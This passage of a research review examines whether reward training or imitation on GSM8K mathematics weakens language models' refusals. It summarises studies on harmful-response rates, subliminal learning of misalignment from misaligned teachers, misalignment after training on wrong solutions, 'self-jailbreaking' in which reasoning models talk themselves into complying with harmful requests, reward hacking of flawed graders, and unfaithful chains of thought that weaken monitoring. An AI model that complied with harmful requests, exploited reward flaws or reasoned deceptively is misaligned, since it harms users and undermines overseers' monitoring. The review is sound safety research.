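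The clearest rise in harmful responses after reward training was in the 32-billion-parameter model, whose rate on BeaverTails went from 9.9% to 15.7%. Each rate has a standard error of about one percentage point, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. The total number of harmful responses across the other four collections barely changed.

Cho and colleagues tested whether the pooled rate had risen and obtained a p-value of 1.000, which they take as evidence that reward training maintains safety. The test shows only that the average did not rise. It could not have detected a rise in one model that was offset by a larger fall in another.

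### What else differed between the two groups

The main text and the table of mathematics scores in Cho and colleagues' paper list GSM8K as the training set for their own three models, but the appendix lists the MATH training set. The SimpleRL-Zoo models trained on both GSM8K and MATH, and CodeR1 trained on programming problems. So at most three of the six reward-trained models learned from GSM8K alone.

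The two imitation-trained models learned from long reasoning traces (114,000 in OpenThinker's case) rather than GSM8K's short solutions, so the comparison with reward training changes the data as well as the method. The amount of learning also differed. Reward training left the 32-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score almost unchanged, at 95.6% compared with 95.5%, and raised its MATH-500 score from 81.6% to 82.2%. OpenThinker's training raised the same model's MATH-500 score to 93.2% and its AIME 2024 score from 13.3% to 60.0%. A model that has learned almost nothing new should keep most of its old behaviour, whatever the training method.

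SimpleRL-Zoo's general seven-billion-parameter model is better evidence for the first view. Its MATH-500 score rose from 64.6% to 78.2%, while its harmful-response rate rose by only 2.6 points, which could be chance. But it started as a base model with a harmful-response rate of 26%, so the result is weak evidence of how well reward training preserves a safety-trained model's refusals.

### Why reward training stays close to its starting point

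Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, offer an explanation that does apply across prompts. In reward training, a model learns from responses it already writes fairly often, whereas imitation can pull it towards solutions it would almost never write. A task usually has many good solutions, and reward training tends to settle on ones near the model's starting point, even without a KL penalty.

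If a model solves a problem with probability p, then discards its wrong solutions and keeps the right ones in their original proportions, its KL divergence from the starting model is log(1/p). Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this is the smallest divergence possible for a model that always solves the problem. For a problem originally solved a quarter of the time, the divergence is 1.4. If the model instead learned to always produce one particular solution that originally had a probability of one in a million, the divergence would be 13.8.

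They also prove that reward training converges to the nearest perfect policy that the model can represent. They acknowledge that the proof makes assumptions about the set of possible policies that neural networks don't generally meet, so it is a reason to expect the tendency but doesn't guarantee it.

To test the idea, the researchers trained dozens of copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems from the Open-Reasoner-Zero collection, varying the settings so that they could compare models with equal mathematics scores. They trained some with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers and using no KL penalty, and trained others to imitate solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. The GRPO models kept nearly the same scores on six general tests as their mathematics improved. The imitation-trained models' scores on those tests fell sharply, even when the models gained little in mathematics.

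Shenfeld and colleagues found that the KL divergence between the old and new models on the new task predicted this forgetting. It explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image experiment, where measures based on changes in the parameters or internal signals did much worse.

In that experiment, a network had to classify handwritten digits as even or odd, and any digit of the right kind counted as correct, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all acceptable answers for a picture of a 6. Imitating arbitrary labels, such as 0 for every even digit, caused more forgetting than reward training did. But when the researchers chose the correct labels closest to the network's original outputs, imitation caused less forgetting than reward training. In a similar test, a language model that imitated the outputs of a reward-trained model forgot as little as that model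 had.

The source of the solutions therefore seems to matter more than whether the model learns by reward or by imitation. This weakens Cho and colleagues' claim that the checkable reward itself protects safety, because a model could get much of the same protection by imitating solutions close to its own.

The six tests covered general knowledge, common sense, common misconceptions, following instructions and programming, but none measured refusal. A model can change very little on mathematics problems and still respond differently to a harmful request, because whether it refuses can depend on the first few words it writes.

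### Imitating GSM8K solutions

The most direct evidence for the second view comes from *When Thinking Backfires* (2025), by Yan, Xu and colleagues, a different team from the Yan and colleagues who wrote *Spurious Rewards Paradox*. Yan, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned eight chat models with LoRA for three epochs to imitate GSM8K's written solutions. GPT-4.1 then scored each model's responses to 300 harmful requests from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful.

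The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to make two edited versions of a set of longer GSM8K solutions written by a language model. They asked it to show careless habits of reasoning in one version and avoid them in the other. The table gives the change in the harmful-response rate, in percentage points.

| Model | GSM8K's own solutions | Long solutions, careless habits removed | Long solutions, careless habits added |
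|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +8.7 | −5.7 | +22.2 |
| Phi3.5-Mini | +5.8 | −6.8 | +21.3 |
| Mistral-7B | +11.3 | +0.3 | +7.7 |
| OLMo2-1B | +0.3 | +1.0 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −0.1 | −2.1 | +21.1 |
| Phi3.5-MoE | +0.7 | −0.7 | +5.7 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | +14.2 | +29.2 | +36.0 |
| OLMoE-7x1B | −0.4 | −0.7 | +4.6 |
| Average | +5.0 | +1.8 | +14.9 |

The average rise of about 5 points after training on GSM8K's own solutions comes mostly from three models: Mixtral, Mistral and Qwen3-4B. Four of the eight models changed by less than a point. Yan and colleagues suggest that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, are less vulnerable. The last four models in the table are of this type. Three of them hardly changed, but the fourth, Mixtral, had the largest rise of the eight.

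Something other than reasoning might have caused the rise, such as exposure to the wording of mathematics problems. To test this, Yan and colleagues trained the models to copy information from the same problems instead of solving them. The harmful-response rate changed by −0.05 points on average, so reading and reproducing the text did no harm. But these models can already copy text, so this training may have changed them less than training on solutions did. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of learning to write in an unfamiliar way.

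Yan and colleagues also report that training on harder problems does more damage. The average rise was 0.9 points after training on MATH401, a set of plain calculations, 1.0 after MATH-500 and 5.0 after GSM8K. But their ranking oddly treats GSM8K's grade-school problems as harder than MATH-500's competition problems, and the amount of training is a more likely explanation. At their batch size, seven passes through MATH401 or MATH-500 give about 90 or 110 updates, while three passes through GSM8K give about 700.

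### Low-effort reasoning

The edited solutions contain three kinds of careless habit, which Yan and colleagues call effort-minimising reasoning patterns: accepting a first idea without checking it, relying on a familiar shortcut instead of analysing the problem, and following only part of the instructions. They identified these patterns by having a language model summarise the reasoning in other models' responses to mathematics problems and harmful requests.

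Adding the habits raised the harmful-response rate by 13 points more, on average, than removing them did. The two sets of solutions were similar in length, so length alone can't explain the gap. One plausible explanation is that training on careless reasoning makes a model more likely to go along with a request without considering whether it should.

This result supports a much narrower version of the second view, that some ways of reasoning are harmful to copy. Five of the eight models became safer after imitating long solutions that lacked the careless habits, and only Mixtral became much less safe. If better reasoning itself weakened refusal, those solutions should have made the models less safe too. Even the narrower claim depends on how cleanly GPT-4o-mini edited the solutions, since it may also have changed their tone or attention to instructions when it added or removed a habit.

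### Shared neurons

Yan and colleagues propose that reasoning and refusal compete for the same neurons in a model. They reworded harmful requests so that a model would reliably refuse them, then identified the neurons whose activity rose most from the original versions to the refused ones.

Setting these neurons to zero raised the harmful-response rate by 13.3 points on average, while zeroing the same number of random neurons lowered it by 2.2. Mathematics accuracy fell by 18.2 points with these neurons zeroed and by 7.3 with the random ones. The researchers conclude that the neurons serve both reasoning and safety. However, they selected the neurons for large differences in activity, which probably favours very active ones. Removing very active neurons could disrupt many abilities at once, including some unrelated to any conflict between reasoning and safety.

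They then defined a score for how much the two abilities interfere during training. Let a be the fall in the neurons' activity on harmful requests and b the rise in their activity on mathematics problems, each measured relative to its size. The score is

2ab / (a + b)

which is large only when both changes are large. If a and b are both 0.20, the score is 0.20. If a is 0.01 and b is 0.39, it is only about 0.02.

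The researchers saved eight checkpoints while training each of four models on GSM8K solutions and calculated how closely several measures correlated with the change in harmful responses. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means none. One of the measures was the KL divergence, which Shenfeld and colleagues recommend.

| Measure | OLMo2-1B | Qwen3-4B | Phi3.5-Mini | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
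| Interference score | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Rise on mathematics (b) alone | 0.78 | 0.76 | −0.18 | 0.79 |
| Fall on harmful requests (a) alone | 0.48 | −0.46 | 0.61 | −0.31 |
| KL divergence | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.13 | −0.80 |

The interference score has the highest average correlation, at 0.65. But the rise on mathematics problems alone correlates nearly as strongly in three of the four models, and the fall on harmful requests is a poor predictor. It should be a better one if competition for neurons caused the loss of safety. With eight checkpoints, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant, and successive checkpoints from one run are not independent. Any two quantities that grow steadily during training will tend to correlate.

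KL divergence from the starting model does not consistently track harmful responses. In Mistral-7B, harmful responses became less common as the divergence grew. These checkpoints are too few to refute the explanation in *RL's Razor*, but they suggest that its measure of forgetting may not apply to refusal.

### Further runs on GSM8K solutions

Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, confirm that training a model to imitate GSM8K solutions can make it less safe. They trained four instruction-tuned models on 7,168 examples, repeated each experiment three times and averaged the harmful-response rate over four sets of requests. They also tried replacing 10% of the examples with safety examples that the model itself generated. The table gives the rates in per cent.

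| Model | Before training | After GSM8K solutions | After GSM8K solutions with 10% safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 7B | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.7 | 9.2 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.4 | 16.9 | 10.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.3 | 50.6 | 14.9 |

All four models became less safe after training on GSM8K alone, and the results varied little between repetitions. Most of Llama's decline in safety came early in training. Its rate of unsafe responses on WildJailbreak, a set of requests that includes disguised harmful ones, rose from 10.5% to 21.5% in the first 3,000 steps and then only to 22.9% by step 7,000.

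Fang and colleagues trained the same models on four other tasks, and the results count against reasoning as the main cause. In HellaSwag the model picks the right ending for a sentence, and in WinoGrande it picks the right word for a gap. It answers both with a single letter, so there is no written reasoning to imitate. The harmful-response rate still rose by an average of 3.3 points after HellaSwag and 4.3 after WinoGrande. It rose by 6.0 points after GSM8K but only 3.3 after MATH, which contains harder problems.

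It is also doubtful that training on GSM8K's solutions improved these models' reasoning, so their loss of safety is hard to describe as a trade-off for better reasoning. Qwen2.5 solved 76.8% of the test problems after the training, whereas Cho and colleagues measured 91.4% for the same model without further training. The two tests may have used different prompts, but Carrino and colleagues also found that imitating given solutions can lower an instruction-tuned model's score.

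To produce the safety examples, Fang and colleagues prompted each model to recall requests it had refused and then to respond to them. They used another model to find unsafe responses and had the original model replace these with refusals. The replacement step was essential for Llama, whose harmful-response rate after GSM8K training was 6.4% with the unedited examples, 4.5% with the unsafe ones removed and 0.4% with them replaced. When the safety examples came from an outside dataset, BeaverTails, and were labelled as safe, Llama's rate rose to 36.8%.

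Adding the self-generated examples hardly affected accuracy on GSM8K. Llama scored 65.3% with them and 65.2% without, while Mistral lost about two points. These results suggest that the training weakens refusal because nothing in the data maintains it, and that a small amount of suitable data can prevent this. If reasoning and refusal competed for limited capacity, preserving refusal should have lowered accuracy more.

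### Models that kept refusing

Other experiments found much less damage. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, trained eight chat models with LoRA on 1,600 examples from each of five harmless datasets, with three runs per combination. After training to imitate GSM8K solutions, seven of the eight models stayed within a few points of their original harmful-response rates, while OLMo-2-13B's rate rose by 23 to 35 points.

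General instruction data did far more damage. Alpaca and Dolly, two collections of everyday requests with helpful answers, each raised the rate by a median of 22 points in the seven main models. Most of those requests need no mathematics and little reasoning. The damage may come from training a model to comply with all kinds of requests, whereas GSM8K contains only a narrow range.

The amount of training may explain part of the contrast with Yan and colleagues, whose models were trained on about 22,000 GSM8K examples, counting repeats. Results also vary by chance. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, three runs with the same model and data typically differed by 5 points, although this figure includes datasets that caused much larger losses. A rise of 4 or 5 points in a single run is therefore weak evidence about a particular model.

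Results can conflict even for the same model. Cao and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B still refused almost all harmful requests after GSM8K training. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, report that the same model became substantially less safe after LoRA training on GSM8K. Both studies used harmful requests from AdvBench, but each added requests from different collections, which may partly explain the conflict. Asif and Amiri's detailed analysis of what goes wrong inside the model comes from training on ten harmful examples, and it may not apply to training on arithmetic.

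Cao and colleagues also examined what changes inside a model that refuses less. They trained a simple classifier on each original model's internal activations to distinguish harmful from harmless requests, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the classifiers still separated the two kinds almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests.

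The difference appeared a few tokens later, just before the response began, where the gap between harmful and harmless requests shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in the models that refused less, compared with 87% in those that kept refusing. After GSM8K training, the gap in OLMo-2-13B shrank to 20–23%.

The fine-tuned models therefore still had the information that a request was harmful, but the connection between that information and refusal had weakened. This result fits the finding that a few hundred safety examples can prevent the damage, since the training would only have to maintain an existing connection. It does not rule out shared neurons, because the classifier shows what information the signals contain, not how the model uses it.

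### The comparison on GSM8K alone

The largest contrast in the debate, a fall of 3 points after reward training and a rise of 25 after imitation, comes from two models that copied long reasoning traces rather than GSM8K's own short solutions. When models imitated the short solutions, the average rise was about 5 points in Yan and colleagues' experiments and 6 in Fang and colleagues'. After reward training on either GSM8K or MATH, Cho and colleagues' two instruction-tuned models showed rises of 2.3 and 4.0 points.

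Researchers on both sides trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its harmful-response rate rose from 14.5% to 16.9% after reward training and from 12.4% to 16.9% after imitating GSM8K solutions. The studies used different requests and judges, and the choice of judge can change the measured rate considerably. For example, Fang and colleagues measured 37.3% for the untrained Mistral with one judge and 23.6% with another. Still, the two rises are similar enough that these studies provide little evidence of a large difference between reward training and imitation on GSM8K itself.

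The two views make different predictions about reward training that greatly improves a model's mathematics. If staying close to the starting point protects refusal, the harmful-response rate should hardly change. If careless reasoning weakens refusal, reward training could also weaken it, because a reward for the final number reinforces careless and careful solutions equally when both reach the right answer. Yan and colleagues did not train any model by reward, and Cho and colleagues did not check whether their models' reasoning had become more careless.

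## Whether safety losses come from the reward, from copied solutions or from reasoning before answering

A model could refuse fewer harmful requests after training on mathematics for at least three reasons. The solutions it copied may have been flawed, the training may have made it reason at length before answering, or the reward itself may have weakened its refusals. Many published reasoning models combine all three factors, because their developers train them first to imitate long solutions and then by reward. Experiments that change one factor at a time are therefore more informative than comparisons of finished models.

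### Correct solutions from a misaligned teacher

Copied solutions can change a model's behaviour even when every one of them is correct. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the experiment in four steps:

1. Researchers give one model, the teacher, some trait, for example by instructing it to love cats.
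2. The teacher answers questions that have nothing to do with the trait.
3. A second model, the student, learns to imitate those answers.
4. The researchers test the student for the trait.

According to a summary in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* by Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), student models that copied a misaligned teacher's number sequences, code or written reasoning became misaligned too. In the GSM8K version, the misaligned teacher's solutions were correct, but it tended to give hostile, deceptive or harmful answers to other questions.

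Askin and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on bad medical or sports responses, after which an average of 83.3% of the copies' answers on those subjects were misaligned. They then trained fresh copies of the original model to imitate these teachers' solutions to 7,500 MATH problems. These students gave misaligned answers 25.6% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the original model. Imitating maths solutions can make a model slightly less safe whoever wrote them, but Fang and colleagues found a rise of only 3.3 points after training on MATH, using a different measure. Most of the 19-point rise in the students therefore probably came from the teachers' misalignment.

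*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms subliminal learning but finds that its strength depends on the trait, the task and the model, and that Ministral does not show it at all. The effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same original model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, which Askin and colleagues also used. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but they trained those models through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI does not disclose the training method.

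### Why a fixed answer check lacks this route

In reward training on GSM8K, the model writes its own solutions, so it has no teacher's text to copy. That alone would not protect it. In another experiment by Askin and colleagues, the student wrote its own solutions to the MATH problems and the misaligned teacher only scored them, yet the student still gave misaligned answers 24.5% of the time. The score for each token was

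log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student gave a word a probability of 0.30 and the teacher gave it 0.45, the word scored +0.41. If the teacher gave it 0.10, the word scored −1.10. Over a whole solution, the student learns a great deal from these scores about which words the teacher prefers, and those preferences contain traces of the teacher's other habits.

The GSM8K check provides far less information than a copied solution does. Every solution to the cookie problem that ends in 6 earns the same reward, whatever words come before the 6. The check can favour a way of writing only if it leads to the right number more often, so the check cannot pass on another model's unrelated traits.

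The KL penalty in GRPO does bring a second model into the training. It has the same form as the teacher's score above, which is the negative KL divergence between student and teacher when averaged over the student's own solutions. But the second model in GRPO is normally a copy of the starting model. If the starting model was safe, any effect the penalty has on safety should be towards safe behaviour. Askin and colleagues found that aligned teachers could undo misalignment in a student through the same kinds of training.

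Safety losses can still arise if a learned model judges the solutions, or if the model being trained imitates another model's solutions before the reward training begins. A developer who reports only the final reward stage may therefore leave out the stage that caused the losses.

### Solutions with mistakes in them

Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, tested a more visible fault by fine-tuning models on mathematics solutions that contained mistakes, at two levels of severity. The models became more inclined to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The paper mainly presents a way to detect such changes using persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activations that correspond to traits such as dishonesty. A shift along one of these directions during training tends to accompany a change in the model's behaviour.

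*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with five levels of error. The researchers had a model write wrong solutions to GSM8K training problems and then rewrite each one three times, making it worse each time. GPT-4.1-mini rated how wrong each solution was, and the researchers sorted them into five groups. They also made a control set of correct solutions in the same style.

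In one problem, the maximum reward is half of 240, and the answer is 90% of that, or 108. A mildly wrong solution sets up 120 × 0.90 correctly but gives 110. A badly wrong one changes the 90% to 10%, doubles 240 instead of halving it, and multiplies the resulting 480 by 0.5 to get 240.

Qwen3.6-27B gave misaligned answers to 4% of a set of unrelated open-ended questions after it was trained to imitate the mildest errors, and to more than 60% after it was trained to imitate the worst. Training on correct answers did not change the rate. The model's general abilities hardly suffered, so the misaligned answers were not simply due to a general loss of ability.

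The researchers attribute the result to how likely the model considered the wrong answers before it was trained on them. They measured the probability it gave to those answers when it had to choose between them and the right ones. The lower this probability, the more misaligned the model became after training. In each of four subjects, the correlation was above 0.8 on one set of test questions and above 0.7 on another, though each figure rests on only a handful of training sets. The worst solutions were also the most absurd, and their absurdity alone might have taught the model to behave like an unreliable speaker.

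A second experiment partly separates the two explanations. The researchers trained the model on 12 false claims about recent events, each in two ways. One set of examples only asserted the claim, while the other described a world in which it was true. The second method produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 claims, apparently because the model believed them more.

These figures measure something different from the harmful-response rate, because most of the test questions do not ask for help with anything harmful. One can also rise without the other. In a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, refusals had already disappeared after the mildest errors, but misaligned answers kept rising as the errors became more severe.

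Reward training on GSM8K should largely avoid this problem too, because it reinforces answers that match a mostly correct key. If OpenAI's estimate of 1.7% holds for the training set, about 127 of its 7,473 problems have serious errors or ambiguities, a far smaller share than in training sets where every answer was wrong.

### The same model with thinking on and off

Some models, including Alibaba's Qwen3, have a setting that determines whether they answer directly or only after long written reasoning. Researchers can use this setting to test the effect of reasoning before answering without any training. Yan and colleagues tested four models this way, and Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, also tested four, two of which were the same size. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that led to a harmful final answer.

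| Qwen3 model | Yan and colleagues, off | Yan and colleagues, on | Latif and colleagues, off | Latif and colleagues, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | – | – | 47.1 | 52.8 |
| 1.7B | – | – | 31.7 | 40.8 |
| 4B | 15.4 | 22.9 | 16.4 | 18.9 |
| 8B | 9.8 | 15.7 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| 30B-A3B | 7.4 | 14.1 | – | – |
| 32B | 7.6 | 23.1 | – | – |

Thinking raised the rate in all eight comparisons. The rate tripled in the 32-billion-parameter model, which was by far the largest rise, and most of the other rises were between 2 and 9 points. Latif and colleagues' result for the 8-billion-parameter model could be due to chance. When they also counted harmful material in the reasoning, the rates rose by 5 to 13 points, because a model sometimes works out harmful details and then declines to give them.

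The extra harm does not closely follow the gain in mathematics. Thinking raised the 32B model's score on AIME problems from 11.7% to 42.9%, but the 30B-A3B model's score rose only from 41.7% to 42.1% while its harmful responses nearly doubled. How a model reasons also seems to matter. When Yan and colleagues inserted a sentence committing the model to one of the careless habits described earlier, such as looking for easy confirmation, harmful responses rose by about 10 points on average.

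Part of the effect may be specific to Qwen3. With thinking off, the model receives an empty reasoning section. Yan and colleagues found components in Qwen3-4B that attend to it just before the model refuses. Disabling these components weakened the internal signs of refusal more than disabling random ones did. The empty section may therefore act as a learned cue to refuse, which other models would not have.

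Comparing the two modes also can't show how the model learned to reason as it does. Both modes use the same parameters, so the comparison isolates the effect of writing the reasoning out, but earlier training determined what the model writes.

This is a reason for caution about the reassuring results for reward training in the previous section. Cho and colleagues began every response with "Let's think step by step", both before and after training. If training had made a model reason about requests it used to refuse immediately, their test could easily have missed the change.

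### Reasoning that ends in compliance

A jailbreak is normally a trick by which a user gets a model to ignore its safety training. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) found that models trained on harmless mathematics or code sometimes ignore it without being tricked. Their reasoning assumes an innocent purpose that the user never mentioned, and they comply with a harmful request. In more than 85% of these cases, the reasoning had already identified the request as harmful.

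The researchers tested nine reasoning models on 313 harmful requests. The original models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, and the reasoning versions did so 60% to 95% of the time. These rates are high partly because the researchers counted any answer that scored 2 or more on a five-point scale as harmful, whereas Yan and colleagues required a 3. The innocent assumptions appeared in 20% to 60% of the cases where a model gave a harmful answer, so they explain only part of the safety loss.

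Most of the nine models had learned to imitate reasoning written by other models, but two had learned by reward alone, according to Yong and Bach. This kind of reasoning can therefore also appear in models trained only by reward. One of the two is Huan and colleagues' version of Qwen3-14B. They trained it from a base model, which would not have had the usual training in refusal, so its harmful answers can't all be attributed to the reward.

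Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*. They trained models to imitate 10,000 long solutions to problems in mathematics, code and general reasoning. Harmful-response rates roughly doubled in Qwen2.5-3B and 7B, and the harm was concentrated in responses where the model reasoned at length. But the rates did not rise in two runs with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 or in one run each with Gemma 3 and Ministral 3.

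One of their runs used training data closer to GSM8K. When Qwen2.5-3B imitated 10,000 ordinary step-by-step solutions from MetaMathQA, a collection of reworked GSM8K and MATH problems, its harmful-response rate rose from 10.0% to 12.7%. That is eight more responses out of 300, which may well be chance. Imitating the long solutions raised the same model's rate to 20.3%. This suggests that copying short arithmetic solutions is less risky than copying long deliberations, although the two collections also differ in subject and source.

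### What a comparison of finished models can show

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 published models, grouped by how they had learned to reason. One test had the models continue offensive text, and an automatic scorer rated the toxicity of the result. Another measured how often they endorsed stereotypes. Lower scores are better on both.

| Test and instruction to the model | Instruction-tuned | SFT | GRPO | Distillation |
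|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, neutral instruction | 17.7 | 41.9 | 31.4 | 20.3 |
| Toxicity, told to avoid toxic text | 13.5 | 40.9 | 20.9 | 13.8 |
| Stereotyping, neutral instruction | 4.9 | 4.5 | 14.4 | 10.5 |
| Stereotyping, jailbreak that names no target group | 1.8 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 8.8 |

Kini and colleagues' results don't cleanly support their conclusion that reward training raises toxicity less than imitation does but increases stereotyping the most. The distilled models also learned by imitation, from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. On the toxicity test, the two imitation groups differ by 21.6 points, and the GRPO group falls about halfway between them, so something other than the method must account for much of the variation.

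The GRPO group contains only three models, and none of them isolates the effect of the reward. DeepScaleR was distilled from DeepSeek-R1 before its reward training, so a comparison with the ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen includes the effects of both steps. The comparison using Qwen3-4B with thinking switched on is a test of reasoning before answering. Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 is a finished release that went through several stages of training.

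The researchers argue that GRPO itself causes the rise in toxicity, because DeepCoder, a model trained on code, showed a similar rise. But DeepCoder's 1.5-billion-parameter version comes from the same distilled model as DeepScaleR, which could explain the similarity. None of the GRPO models was trained on GSM8K alone. The study's headline result, a fall in refusals that took the safety score from 80% to 20%, comes from the distilled models.

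### Reward training straight from a base model

The OLMo 3 models allow a cleaner comparison because the Allen Institute for AI released versions from many stages of training. Some of them, called RL-Zero, went directly from the base model to reward training, with no imitation in between. Latif and colleagues tested them on two sets of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate. From the base model to the version trained by reward on mathematics, the share of unsafe answers fell from 39.0% to 35.1% on SORRY-Bench but rose from 35.4% to 39.2% on AILuminate.

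AILuminate has 1,200 requests, so a rise of 3.8 points is about two standard errors. The results show no consistent effect of mathematics rewards on safety, since changes of similar size went in opposite directions. But the base model had not been trained to refuse, so the comparison can't show whether the same rewards would weaken refusals a model had already learned. The training also included mathematics problems from outside GSM8K.

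The choice of training task made a much larger difference. On SORRY-Bench, reward training on instruction-following brought the unsafe rate down to 10.3%, training on code brought it to 25.7%, and the version labelled "General" had a rate of 55.7%. All three versions started from the same base model. The rates may partly reflect how often each version gave a usable answer, since a rambling response is little help with any request.

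Imitation produced the safest OLMo model: supervised fine-tuning on the developers' ordinary chat data lowered the rate on SORRY-Bench from 39.0% to 3.0%. The reasoning model's rate was 8.9% after the corresponding stage and 7.6% in its final version, after further training that ended with reinforcement learning. Imitation is therefore not harmful in itself, and what the model imitates can matter more than the method.

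### Rewards with other content

Reinforcement learning can amplify misalignment even when the reward is harmless, according to Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), cited by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues. Graders with loopholes are a more obvious danger. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, models learned to exploit flaws in the scoring, and some of these tricks carried over to other tasks.

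Rewards can also improve behaviour. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. They mixed a small number of conversations designed to test these traits into ordinary reinforcement-learning data. The model did better than a comparison model on 44 of 53 tests, which covered areas such as deception, exploiting flawed rewards and harmful advice.

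Both models had the same starting point and the same amount of reinforcement learning, so the improvement came from the added conversations. Rewarding good behaviour only in conversations about health also improved results on tests of deception and other misconduct unrelated to health. The direction is clear, though the 44 improvements are not 44 independent pieces of evidence, because the tests overlap in what they measure.

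The trained model also resisted later attempts to make it misbehave. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, its behaviour outside medicine deteriorated far less than a comparison model's. But the comparison model in that experiment had received no reinforcement learning, so the researchers accept that they can't yet separate the effect of the beneficial traits from that of reinforcement learning in general.

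This and the OLMo results make it hard to attribute safety losses to reinforcement learning itself. A GSM8K reward doesn't score refusals, so any change in them must be a side effect, for example of the model learning to reason before answering.

### Remedies and their cost in mathematics

The simplest remedy is to add examples of safe reasoning to the training data. Yong and Bach retrained a seven-billion-parameter model on its original 1,000 reasoning problems plus 50 safety examples. It then refused more than 95% of harmful requests and lost no accuracy on MATH-500. In about 37% of its safe responses, the model still made an innocent assumption about the request, as described above, but refused anyway. Fang and colleagues similarly found that a small share of safety examples helps keep a model safe when it is trained to imitate GSM8K solutions.

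Zhu and colleagues instead changed what the training optimises. They recorded a model's internal activations for a refusal and for a compliant answer to each of 520 harmful requests. The average difference between the two gives a safety direction, s, at each layer of the model. During fine-tuning, they calculated how far the activations had moved along that direction,

d = (new activations − original activations) · s

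and added 0.5 × d², averaged over selected layers, to the quantity that the training minimises. Squaring d penalises movement in either direction, so the method tries to keep the model's original safety behaviour and not to improve on it.

Latif and colleagues repaired a finished reasoning model, VibeThinker-3B. At each step, their method made 30 copies of the model with small random changes and scored the copies' answers to 15 harmful and 15 harmless requests. It then moved the model towards the changes that scored well, while pulling its parameters back towards their starting values. The copies received a safety instruction during this process, but the final test left it out.

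| Model and remedy | Harmful responses without remedy, % | With remedy, % | Mathematics test | Score without remedy, % | With remedy, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, safety-direction penalty | 20.3 | 10.0 | AIME 2024 | 5.8 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, safety-direction penalty | 25.3 | 11.3 | AIME 2024 | 10.8 | 15.0 |
| VibeThinker-3B, repair after training | 15.4 | 9.9 | MATH-200 | 93.0 | 92.5 |

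The penalty returned both Qwen models to about their original level of safety. Its effect on mathematics is hard to judge, because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems and the scores varied by several points between runs. The penalty lowered scores on the science test GPQA by 2.7 points in the smaller model and 4.4 in the larger one. The fine-tuning had hardly improved either model's reasoning, so the experiment is a weak test of whether the penalty preserves gains in reasoning. The penalty appears to make the larger model safer partly by making it reason at length less often, which is further evidence that the reasoning was a source of the harm.

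After the successful repair, VibeThinker solved one fewer of 200 mathematics problems. Latif and colleagues also tried to repair it with GRPO, using the same kind of safety reward. Its unsafe rate barely changed, at 15.2%, and it solved ten fewer problems. This does not show that GRPO is worse at this task, because the two methods used different training prompts and amounts of sampling. The successful repair also needs confirmation, because it was a single run, the same Claude model scored both the training and the test, and the researchers had already consulted the test requests in earlier experiments.

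## Whether rewarding only the answer keeps the written reasoning sound

People often check a model for deception, or for tricks that exploit a faulty reward, by reading its chain of thought or having another model read it. Students who use a model as a tutor also need its steps to be right. The GSM8K reward depends only on the final number, so wrong reasoning is still rewarded when it reaches the right answer.

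Two mistakes can cancel out and still produce the right answer. In the cookie problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and 16 people share them equally. Suppose a model counts one dozen per batch, which gives 48 cookies, and then divides by 8 people instead of 16. It answers 6 and earns the full reward. If exactly one other solution in a group of eight also reaches 6, GRPO gives both an advantage of +1.73, and the training makes the two false steps more likely. A solution in the same group that uses the right plan but miscalculates 96/16 as 5 gets −0.58.

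Wen and colleagues argue that the reward favours sound reasoning on average, but their argument doesn't show how much faulty reasoning remains after training. It also doesn't show whether the answer depends on the written steps at all, because a model could reach an answer first and then write a correct derivation of it.

### The first careful test on GSM8K

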